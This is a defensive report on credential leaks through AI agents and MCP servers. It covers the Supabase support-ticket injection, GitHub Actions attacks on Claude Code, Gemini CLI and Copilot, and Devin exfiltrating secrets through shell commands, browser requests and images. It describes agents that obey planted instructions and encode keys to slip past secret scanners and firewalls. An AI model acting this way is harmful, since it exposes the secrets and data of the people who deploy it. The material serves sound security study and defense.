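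Many of the secrets remained in forks, which are separate copies of a code repository controlled by other developers. Deleting a line from the original doesn't change the forks, and the team found the same credentials in more than 50 of them. The paper calls these secrets "live", but that seems to mean only that the text was still there. A key that has only been deleted from the repository may still work for anyone who finds a copy, until its owner revokes it and the service that issued it stops accepting it.

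Print statements left in forks are harder to deal with than hardcoded keys. A skill's author can revoke their own hardcoded key, but not the credentials a print statement exposes, because those belong to whoever runs the skill. Every fork that retains the print statement keeps exposing its users' credentials until someone edits that fork or the users stop running it.

Malicious code spreads in the same way, often under new names. After a report about the `bybit-trading` skill, a search by name found four remaining forks. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't uninstall it. TNW's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that people who had already installed a skill from another malicious batch had to remove it by hand.

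Copying is common on ClawHub too, where Li and colleagues found 2,538 groups of nearly identical skills. About a fifth of the groups included copies by different authors. The researchers also looked at known flaws in the outside software that skills depend on. Six months later, skill authors had removed only 1.7% of these flaws, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version by then. Authors may treat leaked credentials more urgently, but routine updates evidently leave most known flaws in place.

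### Later counts

Li and colleagues also searched all 48,682 skills that ClawHub had in March 2026 for code that prints credentials. Without running the code, they traced secrets from environment variables and credential files to print statements. The search flagged 2,511 skills. In 433 of these, the code around the print statement suggested a credential, and a researcher checked each one by hand. Only 22 printed a real secret. The others printed things like a variable's name, a server address or a masked value.

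Those 22 are a minimum. The researchers checked a random 100 of the 2,075 flagged skills that had no such evidence near the print statement and found six real leaks. That suggests about 125 more leaks across the 2,075, though with so small a sample the number could be from about 60 to 260. In five of the six, the script read the secret in a different function or file from the one that printed it.

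Adding the two figures gives roughly 147 skills, or 0.3% of ClawHub. For SkillsMP, the figure is 352 of 17,022, or 2.1%. Some of the gap must come from differences between the marketplaces, and more than half of ClawHub's skills contain no code. The methods also differ. A search that starts from environment variables and files could miss the `google-workspace` tokens because Google issues them during login, whereas running a skill can reveal secrets that exist only at runtime.

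The SkillsMP figure also includes skills that leaked only under attack. Counting leaks through any channel, 200 of the 437 careless skills there leaked in two or more normal runs, which is 1.2% of the sample. Between 0.3% and 1.2% is a more reasonable estimate than 3.1% for the share of skills that reliably leak through carelessness when nobody is attacking.

In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate for MCP servers. They analyzed the code of 10,655 servers and flagged 1,317 (12.4%) for leaking credentials or personal information. But most of these findings come from one rule, matched on 1,110 servers, that looks for passwords, tokens and keys that a server prints or logs. In a local MCP server, such text normally goes to logs, not to the model.

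Only two of the six rules cover secrets that flow into a tool's result, and both also count secrets in outgoing web requests. One matched 43 servers and the other 10, for a total of at most 53, or 0.5% of all servers. Some of those matches may be harmless. One of the paper's examples of a leak is a server that loads a key for the search company Brave and puts it in the header of its web requests, which is how programs normally use such a key. But none of the rules specifically covers error messages, which is how the shop's password reached the model. Yan and colleagues checked 200 flagged servers by hand and judged 192 of them to be real leaks, but that doesn't measure how many leaking servers the rules missed.

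When a server is on the public internet, a secret in a tool's result can reach people who have no connection to the agent. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 working remote servers, or 40.55%, let anyone call their tools without logging in. Most of those tools may return nothing sensitive. In a random sample of the open servers, one exposed real sensitive information. But if an open server offered a tool such as `get-env`, a stranger could call it and read the passwords without going through a model.

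## Database connection strings and the accounts behind them

The shop's database password reached the model through an error message. Some database companies provide tools that return the whole connection string when the model calls them. In both cases, the harm depends on the permissions of the account behind the string, which are often broad by default.

### Tools that return the string

Neon hosts PostgreSQL databases and runs an MCP server for managing them. In March 2025, it announced a tool for this server, `get_connection_string`, which returns the user's connection string (Neon, 2025). The tool is useful to a coding agent that has created a database for a new application, because the agent must put the string in the application's settings before the application can connect.

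Ratnaditya-J, in *[Security Audit] AgentWard Permission Analysis*, a review posted to Neon's code repository by March 2026, reported that `get_connection_string` and `create_project` both returned complete connection strings, including the password, and that these strings stayed in the model's context and in conversation logs. The reviewer suggested returning the host, database and account name without the password.

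Glama's copy of Neon's documentation from February 2026 lists `get_connection_string` among the tools available in read-only mode. At that time, an agent with a shell could therefore fetch the database password through the restricted server, then log in with an ordinary database program that the restriction didn't cover.

Neon has since changed both tools. Claude Marketplaces' *Neon*, a directory entry with the server's documentation as of November 2026, explains that read-only mode now withholds `get_connection_string` because the string "carries a privileged role password". `create_project` no longer returns a connection string. An agent with write access can still call `get_connection_string`.

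Agents may also be able to get the password through a newer tool. In late November 2026, Neon's *Changelog* announced that agents can call any route in Neon's API through the server. The announcement mentions no exception for routes that return passwords, so operators who rely on read-only mode should check what the tool can fetch.

Other database hosts have similar tools. Prisma's *MCP server* documentation lists a `ListConnectionStringsTool`, and Nile's server can issue a connection string with new credentials. PolicyLayer, which sells controls for agents, rates the Nile tool as low risk in *get-connection-string* because it only reads data. As with `get-env`, though, reading is enough to expose a secret. Composio, which provides ready-made connections between agents and other services, has an action that adds a PostgreSQL user to an existing Neon project and returns the new user's password.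 Its documentation advises storing the password securely, but the model that called the action has already received it.

MongoDB's official server instead requires the model to supply a connection string to open a new connection, according to Glama's *connect*. If the operator configured the string beforehand, the model never needs to call the connection tool. Otherwise, somebody has to put the string in the conversation first.

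Removing these tools from an MCP server is not enough if the agent can run shell commands. Neon's *connection-string* page documents a command that prints the connection string, including the password, once a developer has logged in to Neon's command-line program. An agent working in the same terminal normally inherits that login.

Cockroach Labs, which makes CockroachDB, went further and discouraged passwords. When its MCP server runs on the user's computer, the server rejects password logins by default, because the application that starts it can read the password from its environment. The company recommends certificates instead. A client with a certificate proves that it has a private key without sending the key, so the connection string doesn't need a password. But the key is still a file on the computer, and an agent with permission to open it could copy it.

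### Which connection errors contain the password

PolicyLayer's *Credential leak via error messages* covers the accidental route that the shop's password took. As of April 2026, the company had found no named incident in which a tool's error gave an agent a live key that later appeared in a public transcript. The page includes an example error from psycopg2, a popular Python library for PostgreSQL, that quotes a full connection string. It gives no source for the example, and an ordinary failed login looks different:

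`connection to server at "db.shop.internal" (10.0.4.12), port 5432 failed: FATAL: password authentication failed for user "orders_app"`

This message comes from PostgreSQL's client library, which psycopg2 uses. It reveals the server and the account name but not the password. An outage produces a similar message.

The password can appear when the library fails to understand the string. SQLAlchemy, another Python library, uses connection strings that begin with `postgresql+psycopg2://`. PostgreSQL's client library recognizes only `postgresql://` and `postgres://`, and treats anything else as a list of settings in the form `name=value`. If a developer gives it the SQLAlchemy version of the shop's string, it complains about a missing equals sign and quotes the text it could not parse:

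`missing "=" after "postgresql+psycopg2://orders_app:maple-7731@db.shop.internal:5432/orders" in connection info string`

A password with an unencoded `@` can partly leak through an error message. If the password were `maple@7731`, the library would treat the `@` as the end of the password and `7731` as the start of the server's name. It would then report that it could not find a host called `7731@db.shop.internal`.

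Both errors result from a badly written string, so they are more likely while someone is setting up an application, a common job for coding agents, than during an outage. But a database library that avoids exposing the string offers no protection if the developer's own code adds it to the message, as happened at the shop.

A server can avoid all of these leaks by writing its own error and never passing on the library's text. PolicyLayer recommends returning a generic error with a random reference number, and keeping the details in a log on the server. In outline, the shop's version could look like this:

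```python
try:
    connection = connect(DATABASE_URL)
except Exception as error:
    reference = new_reference()
    private_log.write(reference, error)
    return "Could not connect to the orders database. Reference: " + reference
```

The agent can pass the reference to an employee, who looks up the real error. The log may now contain the password, so the shop has to restrict who can read it.

A generic error gives the agent little information, but a server can choose useful details to add without including a password. According to Releasebot's *Neon Release Notes*, Neon's server now responds to an unknown database name with a list of the valid ones. When Neon's API doesn't respond, the error message indicates whether it is safe to retry.

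Query errors call for more caution. Neon's *Changelog* for November 2026 adds PostgreSQL's error code, position, detail and hint to failed queries. The code and position are fairly harmless, but when PostgreSQL rejects a change that breaks one of a table's rules, the detail may include the values in the failing row. If that table stores access tokens, the error could include one.

### A support ticket and a table of tokens

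A model can also expose secrets that a company stores in its database as ordinary data. In July 2025, the AI security company General Analysis demonstrated this with the MCP server of Supabase, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases. The demonstration used an invented company whose database held customers' support messages and a private table, `integration_tokens`, with access tokens for other services.

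Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the main steps of the attack. The attacker files a support ticket containing instructions for the company's coding assistant. Later, a developer asks the assistant, running in Cursor, to list the latest tickets. The assistant queries the database and reads the attacker's message along with the others. It follows the instructions, reads the token table and adds the contents to the attacker's ticket as a new message, which the attacker can see by opening the ticket.

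The agent exposed the tokens when it read the private table, then disclosed them further when it wrote them into the ticket. The attacker never learned how the agent logged in to the database and didn't need to, so hiding the connection string from the model would have made no difference.

Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, calls this kind of attack a "lethal trifecta". It needs an agent with access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Most such attacks rely on a user connecting several MCP servers that together provide all three. Supabase's server provided all three by itself, because the agent could send messages to the attacker by editing a ticket.

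The demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. Supabase's September 2025 reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*, states that nobody had reported a real customer losing data this way. But a victim might not notice, since the agent would be using its normal account to run permitted queries.

### Row-level security and the service-role key

The company in the demonstration had turned on row-level security, a PostgreSQL feature that limits which rows of a table an account can see. The database's owner writes a rule, called a policy, and PostgreSQL applies it to every query from the accounts it covers. Suppose the shop has a support team for its northern region, with a database account called `north_support`. After turning on row-level security for the `orders` table, the shop could add this policy:

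```sql
CREATE POLICY north_only ON orders
  FOR SELECT TO north_support
  USING (region = 'north');
```

If the team's agent then queries all orders, PostgreSQL returns only the northern ones. The limit holds even if planted text causes the agent to query for more.

According to General Analysis, row-level security did not protect the token table because the assistant connected through `service_role`. Supabase provides this account for trusted programs on a company's own servers, such as a nightly billing job that needs every customer's records. PostgreSQL lets an administrator exempt an account from row-level security, and `service_role` is exempt. A program uses the account by presenting the service-role key, a signed token that names the account. The key is a bearer credential, and according to SailPoint's *Supabase Service Role JWT*, it gives full administrative access to the project,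 including every table.

Supabase disputes the claim that MCP bypasses row-level security. It writes that the rules "remain fully enforced", though the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. That is technically correct, but PostgreSQL's rules did not protect the tokens because they exempted the account the agent was using.

A policy can also fail with an account it does cover. Web applications often use one database account for all customers and, before each query, set a PostgreSQL variable to the logged-in customer's number. The policies then compare each row with that variable. This works as long as the application writes the queries, but a model that can run any SQL can set the variable to another customer's number. Policies tied to the account itself, like the one for `north_support`, don't have this weakness.

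### What Supabase changed

Supabase first tried to make the model less likely to follow instructions planted in query results. Its engineers wrapped the results in warnings not to follow such instructions, and tested the warnings on less capable models, which are easier to fool. They also experimented with using models to detect dangerous content. Supabase says these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it.

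The company also recommends keeping manual approval on, so that a person must agree to each tool call. In the demonstration, a developer who had asked for a list of tickets could have noticed a request to read `integration_tokens`. But Supabase warns that people tire of approving requests, and that an attacker may be able to push the suspicious part of a request off the screen.

Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data (the data of a live service), but it acknowledges that many of its users have no other database. People who build applications mostly by prompting a model often work alone, without a security team, and develop directly on the live database.

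By July 2026, Supabase was hosting the MCP server itself, with users logging in through their browser. The documentation from Supabase describes three limits that an operator can set by adding them to the server's web address:

| Setting | Effect | If the operator leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `read_only=true` | Runs SQL as a read-only database user and disables tools that make changes | The agent can change data |
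| `project_ref` | Confines the agent to one project and removes account-wide tools | The agent can reach every project in the organization |
| `features` | Offers only the chosen groups of tools | The agent gets seven of the eight groups |

Supabase recommends the first two settings for everyone, and its dashboard includes them in the addresses it generates. But they are not built-in defaults, and the basic address in the documentation includes none of the settings. Someone who copies that address gives the agent write access to every project.

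In read-only mode, the attack on the token table would fail at the last step, because the database would not let the agent add a message to the ticket. Willison pointed this out in July 2025, when the mode already existed, but he still considered a read-only connection enormously risky and asked Supabase to warn users more explicitly. The agent could still read the tokens into its context, and if it also had an email or web-browsing tool, an attacker could plant text instructing it to send the tokens out through that tool.

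The other two settings would have helped less here. The tickets and tokens were in the same project, so `project_ref` would not have separated them. Turning off the database tools would have protected the tokens, but the agent needed those tools to read the tickets.

An account that can read only support messages would suit the job better. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP* describes a similar defense that uses a policy in the software running the agent's tools to limit a support engineer's agent to the two support tables. PostgreSQL can impose the same limit through the permissions of the agent's account. The agent might still follow the instructions in the attacker's ticket, but PostgreSQL would reject the query for the tokens.

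Supabase's current server also avoids returning powerful keys. Its `get_publishable_keys` tool returns only keys meant for web pages and phone apps, where any user can find them. These keys are safe to expose only if the developer has turned on row-level security and written sensible policies, which limit what the keys can access.

### One leaked string, three accounts

The support account is an example of least privilege, and PostgreSQL provides several ways to apply the principle. The simplest is to give each program its own account, so that the shop can block a leaked password without interrupting everything else. For an agent that writes daily sales reports, a database administrator could create this one:

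```sql
CREATE ROLE sales_agent LOGIN PASSWORD 'birch-2094'
  VALID UNTIL '2026-12-05 10:15+00';
GRANT USAGE ON SCHEMA reports TO sales_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON reports.daily_orders, reports.daily_refunds
  TO sales_agent;
```

A schema is a named group of tables within a database. `reports.daily_orders` and `reports.daily_refunds` are views, which are saved queries that behave like tables. They show the daily number and value of orders and refunds, without customers' names. By default, a view reads the underlying tables with its owner's permissions, so `sales_agent` needs no access to those tables. The first command also makes the password expire at 10:15, 15 minutes after the administrator created it.

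The table compares the agent's database account with two that have broader permissions, assuming a thief has obtained the agent's connection string and can reach the database server. The owner's account has full control of the shop's tables.

| What the thief could do | Owner | Read-only on all tables | Read-only on two views for 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| See daily sales totals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
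| Copy customers' addresses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copy access tokens stored in tables | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancel orders or delete tables | Yes | No | No |
| Log in again tomorrow | Yes, until someone changes the password | Yes, until someone changes the password | No |

A thief with the owner's connection string could also plant code in the database that runs whenever an order changes. On many hosted databases, the owner can create new accounts. Changing the stolen password would not remove the planted code or any new accounts, so the shop would have to inspect the whole database after the theft.

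Read-only access to every table prevents that kind of tampering but still allows a serious data breach. The thief can copy the entire customer list in a few minutes. If the tables also hold access tokens for the shop's payment company or delivery service, the thief can try them there, and those tokens may allow changes. In the Supabase demonstration, everything of value to the attacker came from reading one table.

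The third account reveals some sales figures, which a competitor might want but which wouldn't harm any customer.

PostgreSQL checks a password's expiry date only at login, so a thief who connects at 10:14 can stay connected after the password expires at 10:15. To enforce the 15-minute limit fully, the shop would also have to close the account's open connections. It would have to do the same after changing a leaked password. Neon notes that changing the password leaves the account name, server and database name in its connection strings the same, so anyone who saw the old string still knows where to try the next leaked password.

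Accounts with narrow permissions also take work. Each new kind of report may need another view, and a trusted program has to create a new password for every task. A developer in a hurry may find it easier to give the agent the owner's connection string, especially when owner access is the default. Neon's server, for example, runs SQL as the database owner unless the operator chooses another account.

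Asking an agent to create an account with limited permissions can also go wrong. Until November 2026, any database account that an agent created through Neon's server was an administrator, even if the agent had been asked for a read-only one. Neon then added an option to make the account read-only or read-write, but if the agent omits it, the new account is still an administrator.

### Read-only modes that the database enforces

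An MCP server can offer a read-only mode even when it logs in to the database with an account that can write, so the protection depends on how the server stops the agent from writing. Neon's *Data masking (Beta)* (November 2025 release notes) introduced a read-only mode for Neon's server as a way to operate safely. But Neon's February 2026 documentation warned that the mode restricted which tools the agent could use, not which SQL it could run, and that `run_sql` could still insert, update and delete data.

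Ratnaditya-J found that the server did mark each transaction as read-only, so the warning may have been out of date. A transaction is a group of database commands that succeed or fail together, and PostgreSQL refuses changes inside a read-only one. But the mark lasts only as long as the transaction, and an agent that can send several commands may be able to end it:

```sql
BEGIN READ ONLY;
COMMIT;
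DELETE FROM orders;
```

The server adds the first line. The agent sends `COMMIT`, which ends the protected transaction, and the deletion then runs with the account's full permissions. Neon has therefore removed `run_sql_transaction`, which accepts a series of commands, from read-only mode. The remaining tool, `run_sql`, accepts one command at a time and runs each in its own read-only transaction.

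Neon has also added a `roleName` setting that makes the server run all the agent's SQL as one chosen database account. If that account has no permission to delete orders, the agent can't delete them even by ending the transaction early. The server doesn't reveal the account's password, and it disables `get_connection_string`. If the account can't log in, the request fails, and the server doesn't try again as the owner.

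The setting limits only SQL, so the agent's other tools can still do whatever the user's Neon login or API key allows, which may include deleting a database branch. Also, if the server connects with an API key, `roleName` is part of a URL in a configuration file, so an agent that can read the key and edit the file can remove the limit.

PyPI's *dbread* describes a program that puts five layers of protection between a model and a database, and calls the read-only database user the only layer that nobody can bypass. The other four depend on the program recognizing harmful queries, whereas PostgreSQL checks an account's permissions on every query, however the model words it.

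### Working on a copy

Neon, like Supabase, advises against connecting agents to production databases. In its documentation from May 2026, Neon recommends the MCP server only for development and testing, and tells users to work with anonymized data. Both companies offer branches, which are separate copies of a database where an agent can make changes without affecting the live one.

A branch may still contain sensitive data. Supabase's tool builds a new branch from the production database's migrations, the recorded changes to its structure. A Neon branch also starts with the parent's data. In December 2026, Neon described giving its own coding agents a branch of production for each request so that they "work with real data". An agent on such a branch can't delete a customer's order from the live database, but it can read the customer's address, and any access tokens in the copied tables may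 still work.

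## Build agents that published their credentials

In the Supabase demonstration, an attacker used a support ticket to steer an agent that could read private data. Public software projects also receive messages from strangers, and many now have an agent read each one as it arrives. Since late 2025, security researchers have shown several times that such a message can make the agent publish the project's keys.

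### Jobs that read strangers' messages

Anyone with a GitHub account can file an issue (a bug report or request) or open a pull request (a proposed change to the code) in a public project. GitHub Actions, the site's automation service, can start a job each time this happens. The project's maintainers describe the job in a workflow file, and GitHub normally runs it on a temporary machine called a runner.

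Build jobs used to run fixed scripts, such as tests. With an agent, they can also label new issues, find duplicates or review a change for security flaws. The large AI companies offer ready-made components for this, called actions. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a GitHub search in September 2026 found about 30,300 workflow files that mention Anthropic's Claude Code action, 2,200 that mention OpenAI's Codex action and 1,600 that mention Google's Gemini CLI action. The counts don't show how many of those workflows a stranger can trigger.

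A job like this usually holds at least two secrets. The agent's program needs an API key for the model, and GitHub gives each job a `GITHUB_TOKEN`, an access token for the project. Some workflows add cloud keys or credentials for publishing new versions of the software. The agent posts its answer in a public comment, where the stranger who wrote the original message can read it.

By default, GitHub withholds the project's secrets from jobs that start when an outsider opens a pull request from a fork. Jobs that start from an issue don't have this protection. Maintainers who want an agent to review outside contributions automatically may also choose the `pull_request_target` trigger, which supplies the secrets.

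### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, Aikido Security, which sells code scanning, published the first of two major disclosures, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*. *PromptPwnd* names four affected products: Gemini CLI, the Claude Code and Codex actions, and GitHub's AI Inference. It describes one case in detail, a workflow in Google's own Gemini CLI project that used the agent to sort new issues.

The workflow put each issue's title and text into the model's prompt and gave the agent access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud access token and a `GITHUB_TOKEN` that could change issues and pull requests. Google had limited the agent to four shell commands, which printed text or let it view, edit and comment on issues. Aikido's test issue began as an ordinary complaint about a login button and continued with text disguised as the project's own instructions. The agent followed those instructions and replaced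 the issue's description with the Gemini key and the GitHub token, which anyone could have copied if the project were public.

An agent may be able to publish its credentials without the keys entering its context. When a command contains the name of an environment variable, the shell fills in the value as it runs the command, so the model only has to write the name. A check on what the model reads would then miss the keys.

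The workflow passed the issue's text through environment variables, which prevents an older attack in which the shell runs a stranger's text as part of a command. But the model still read the text and could follow any instructions in it.

Aikido tested a private copy of the project with test credentials, so no real keys leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of Aikido's report, though the post doesn't describe the change. According to Daelman, at least five Fortune 500 companies had workflows with the same weakness, but he doesn't name them. The disclosure shows that a real workflow was vulnerable, but not that anyone had stolen credentials from one.

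For the other three products, the danger depends on optional settings. The Claude Code action normally runs only for people who can change the project's code, but maintainers can open it to everyone with `allowed_non_write_users`. Daelman found that an attacker could then almost always obtain a powerful `GITHUB_TOKEN`, even if the workflow didn't put the attacker's text into the prompt, because Claude would fetch it itself. Codex has a similar limit and a second safety setting, and it is at risk only if maintainers weaken both. GitHub's AI Inference becomes risky when maintainers connect it to GitHub's MCP server.

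### Comment and Control

*Comment and Control* (Guan, April 2026) describes successful attacks on three agents. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, found the first attack himself and worked on the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University.

| Agent | Where the planted text was | What the agent published | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Title of a pull request | Anthropic API key and GitHub token | Comment on the pull request, and the job's log |
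| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Title and comments of an issue | Gemini API key | Comment on the issue |
| GitHub's Copilot agent | Hidden part of an issue | Four credentials, including two GitHub access tokens | File in a new pull request |

Anthropic's agent reviews proposed changes for security flaws. The program that ran it put the pull request's title straight into the prompt, set no limits on the agent's tools and passed on every environment variable. The agent followed instructions that an attacker had put in the title, collected the secrets from the runner and reported them as a security finding. Lyons (2026), in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, adds that the attacker could then restore an innocent title, close the pull request and delete the agent's comment, so a maintainer who looked later might see nothing wrong.

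The Gemini attack used a fake section of the prompt to tell the agent that it was in a safe environment where it could share keys. This overrode Google's safety instructions.

GitHub had protected Copilot much better, with three barriers outside the model. The first removed secrets from the environment of the agent's shell. But the program that started the shell still held them, as did an MCP server on the same machine, and the shell could inspect both. The second scanned the agent's changes for text that looked like a GitHub token, but it missed the secrets because the agent had encoded the output. The third was a firewall that blocked connections to unapproved sites. It had to allow GitHub, since Copilot delivers its work there, and the agent published the secrets in an ordinary pull request.

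The Copilot attack required a maintainer to assign the issue to the agent. The maintainer would have seen only a harmless request, because the attacker had put the instructions in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display. An agent that reads the issue's raw text still receives the comment.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its agent 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command the agent had used to list the secrets and added a warning to its documentation. Guan points out that blocking one command is a weak fix because other commands can read the same information. Google paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue, then reopened it after Guan used Copilot's own code to show that GitHub had meant to prevent this. GitHub called the weakness an architectural limitation, paid $500 and said it was exploring further restrictions.

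According to Lyons, none of the three companies published a security advisory or obtained a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a flaw. Guan told her that some users had set their workflows to keep using a vulnerable version. Without an advisory, they might never learn they should update.

Microsoft soon found another gap in Anthropic's protections, this time in the Claude Code action. When strangers could trigger the action, its shell ran in a sandbox without the secrets, but its file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox and could open a system file that listed them. Microsoft's test prompt also made the model alter the key before printing it, so that neither the model nor GitHub's secret scanner would block it. Microsoft reported this on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to such files on May 5.

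### Devin's network requests and images

An agent can also send keys directly to an attacker's server, where nobody else sees them. The security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this in August 2025 with Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition. As he explains in Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, users can store secrets with Devin, which receives them as environment variables. Rehberger planted instructions in a GitHub issue and asked Devin to investigate it. Devin's first attempts to send out the variables failed, but it kept correcting its command until it succeeded.

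Devin could send the secrets with a shell command or by using its browser to open a web address that contained them. It could also display an image in its chat with the user. The image's address pointed to the attacker's server and included the secrets, so the server received them when the chat window tried to load the image.

All three methods need a connection to a site the attacker controls, and Devin had unrestricted internet access by default. A firewall on Devin's machine could block the shell and browser requests, but not necessarily the image, which the user's own browser may load. Rehberger recommended restricting Devin's internet access and refusing to display images from untrusted sites. Cognition had apparently already blocked a similar method by turning off link previews for Devin's messages in Slack. Previews load links automatically, so they could have sent out a secret without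 anyone clicking.

Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report in April 2025 but didn't answer his later questions about fixes. The security vendor Adversa AI has since found, in *Devin Agent Security Risks*, that Devin removes secrets only from the chat display. That may prevent leaks through images, but it doesn't prevent leaks through the shell or browser.

### Three conditions and the fixes that remove them

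Each of these thefts required all three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta": untrusted text, access to a secret and a way to send the secret out. Microsoft recommends a "Rule of Two", under which no workflow has all three. Microsoft's version of the third part also includes any ability to change things.

Limiting who can trigger a job keeps untrusted text from reaching the agent. This is effective, but it leaves a triage agent with few issues to sort. Maintainers can instead approve each outside contribution before the agent sees it, but this stops an attack only if they notice it. Once they approve the job, the agent is as exposed as before. Removing HTML comments before the agent reads an issue would have stopped the Copilot attack but not the one on Anthropic's agent, which used a visible title.

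Withholding keys is easier to combine with reading strangers' messages. An agent that labels issues doesn't need a cloud key or a token that can change the project's code. The API key is harder to remove because the agent needs some way to pay for the model, and both disclosures included a stolen API key.

Preventing leaks is hardest when the agent's task is to publish something. Google's agent was allowed to edit issues and Copilot was allowed to submit code, so neither needed a connection to an outside server to leak a credential. A build job could restrict an agent to choosing from a fixed list of labels, which leaves little room for a key, but an agent that writes review comments can't work under such a tight limit.

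Isbarov and colleagues tested several defenses by running real workflows in temporary GitHub projects. Four of the nine attacks stole credentials. The others made the agent overlook a flaw in the code or ran up the project's bill. Three of the four thefts used an instruction file, such as AGENTS.md, that the attacker included in the proposed change. The agent's program loaded this file as though the project's owners had written it.

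| Defense | Condition it removes | Thefts that still worked | Ordinary tasks that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Don't save the GitHub token with the copied code | Secrets in reach, partly | 1 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | Secrets in reach | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| Delete instruction files from the proposed change | Untrusted text, partly | 1 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
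| Run only for trusted authors | Untrusted text | 0 of 4 | 4 of 5 |

When a job copies a project's code to the runner, the standard copying step also stores the GitHub token in a settings file there. Maintainers can prevent this with one line, `persist-credentials: false`, which broke no ordinary tasks in these tests. One theft still succeeded with that setting because it took the Gemini API key from the agent's own program instead. Restricting the agent's tools stopped all four thefts but broke one ordinary task that needed the shell.

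The researchers ran each attack only five times. For Gemini, they also had to change the standard trigger to give outside pull requests access to the project's secrets. Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted the instruction files that worked on seven other models.

Restricting the agent's tools may also not be enough if a later step in the workflow uses the agent's answer. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions, treats this as a separate pattern, in which a stranger's text influences the agent's output and a script then acts on that output. The script may have secrets and permissions that the agent lacks.

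### What vendors leave to their users

Anthropic told Guan that its security reviewer "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". According to the documentation, users should run it only on trusted pull requests and turn on GitHub's option requiring approval for all outside contributors. This leaves users responsible for keeping hostile text away from the agent. The Claude Code and Codex actions, by contrast, have default limits, so they become less safe only if the user changes something.

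The vendors have a reasonable case that only the maintainers know which contributors to trust and which keys a job needs, but many maintainers get this wrong. In *The (In)security Landscape of AI-Powered GitHub Actions (Part 2/2)*, the cloud security company Wiz reports widespread misconfigurations in working projects with a combined total of more than 200,000 GitHub stars. Wiz also found ways around the trigger limits in some non-default configurations, which a maintainer could hardly have anticipated.

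In August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat security conference. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole secrets from the repositories of the three companies that make these agents, using the default configurations. It is a lot to expect a volunteer who maintains a small project to set up the agents safely when the companies that make them couldn't.

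Anthropic, at least, responded more publicly to this disclosure. It issued several patches and eventually assigned a CVE number, according to eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026*. In a later attack on Claude Code, described by SC Media, the researchers hid stolen data in requests to a repository they controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A firewall that allows a whole site offers little protection if anyone can open an account there.

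Separating the agent from its keys doesn't protect other private data. Microsoft recommends GitHub's Agentic Workflows as a source of safer designs. But in *GitLost*, Levi describes how researchers at Noma Security used an issue in an organization's public project to make an agent in that system reveal the contents of the organization's private projects. The leak exposed private data rather than the job's keys, although private code often contains keys.

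### Attempts on real projects

Most of this evidence comes from researchers attacking their own test projects, but Isbarov and colleagues cite one case with a real victim, the coding agent Cline. On February 17, 2026, somebody published an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line program. Isbarov and colleagues describe the attack as combining prompt injection, cache poisoning and credential theft. Cache poisoning means planting altered files in storage that later jobs reuse. An attacker may therefore be able to reach a publishing key even if the job that runs the agent has no access to it.

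Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched for prompt injection attempts in about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, most of them from June to September 2026. They found 43 attacks hidden in HTML comments, including 19 attempts to steal secrets. The targets included projects run by Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub. In July 2026, an attacker posted an issue in the Gemini CLI project with instructions for the agent that looks for duplicates. The instructions named the agent's real shell tool and directed it to copy the GitHub token in a disguised form. The attacker had evidently read the project's public workflow file.

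One attack in 3.3 million items is very rare, but the search covered only hidden text and would have missed a malicious title like Guan's. Researchers hoping for a bounty may also have written some of the 43 attacks. The study doesn't establish whether any of the attacks succeeded against the real agents.

Nakibly and Babo tested all 43 attacks on five recent models with simulated tools. Four models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, at least partly carried out eight attacks, including four of the 19 that sought secrets. Small models are a natural choice for a job that runs on every new issue, so the agents most exposed to strangers may also be the easiest to fool. No model complied when the researchers removed the HTML comments, but removing them also deletes the hidden notes that some projects use to coordinate their own agents.

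By November 10, 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. Maintainers had closed some of the issues, but closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so an agent that searches old reports can still read it.

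## Passwords saved in Claude Code's approval file

The thefts from build jobs needed an attacker to plant text, but developers can also publish secrets with no attacker involved. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a file of the commands its users have approved, including any secrets in them. In early November 2026, Apiiro, a company that sells security software, reported 1,379 secrets in public copies of this file.

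### From an approved command to a public file

Suppose the shop's developer asks Claude Code how many orders the shop has on record. The agent reads the project's `.env` file, finds the connection string and proposes a database command that contains the password. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs most shell commands. *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (Blanco, 2026) lists four options in the approval menu: approve once, approve and stop asking, switch to automatic mode, or refuse. The developer expects to need the command again, so they pick "Yes, and don't ask again".

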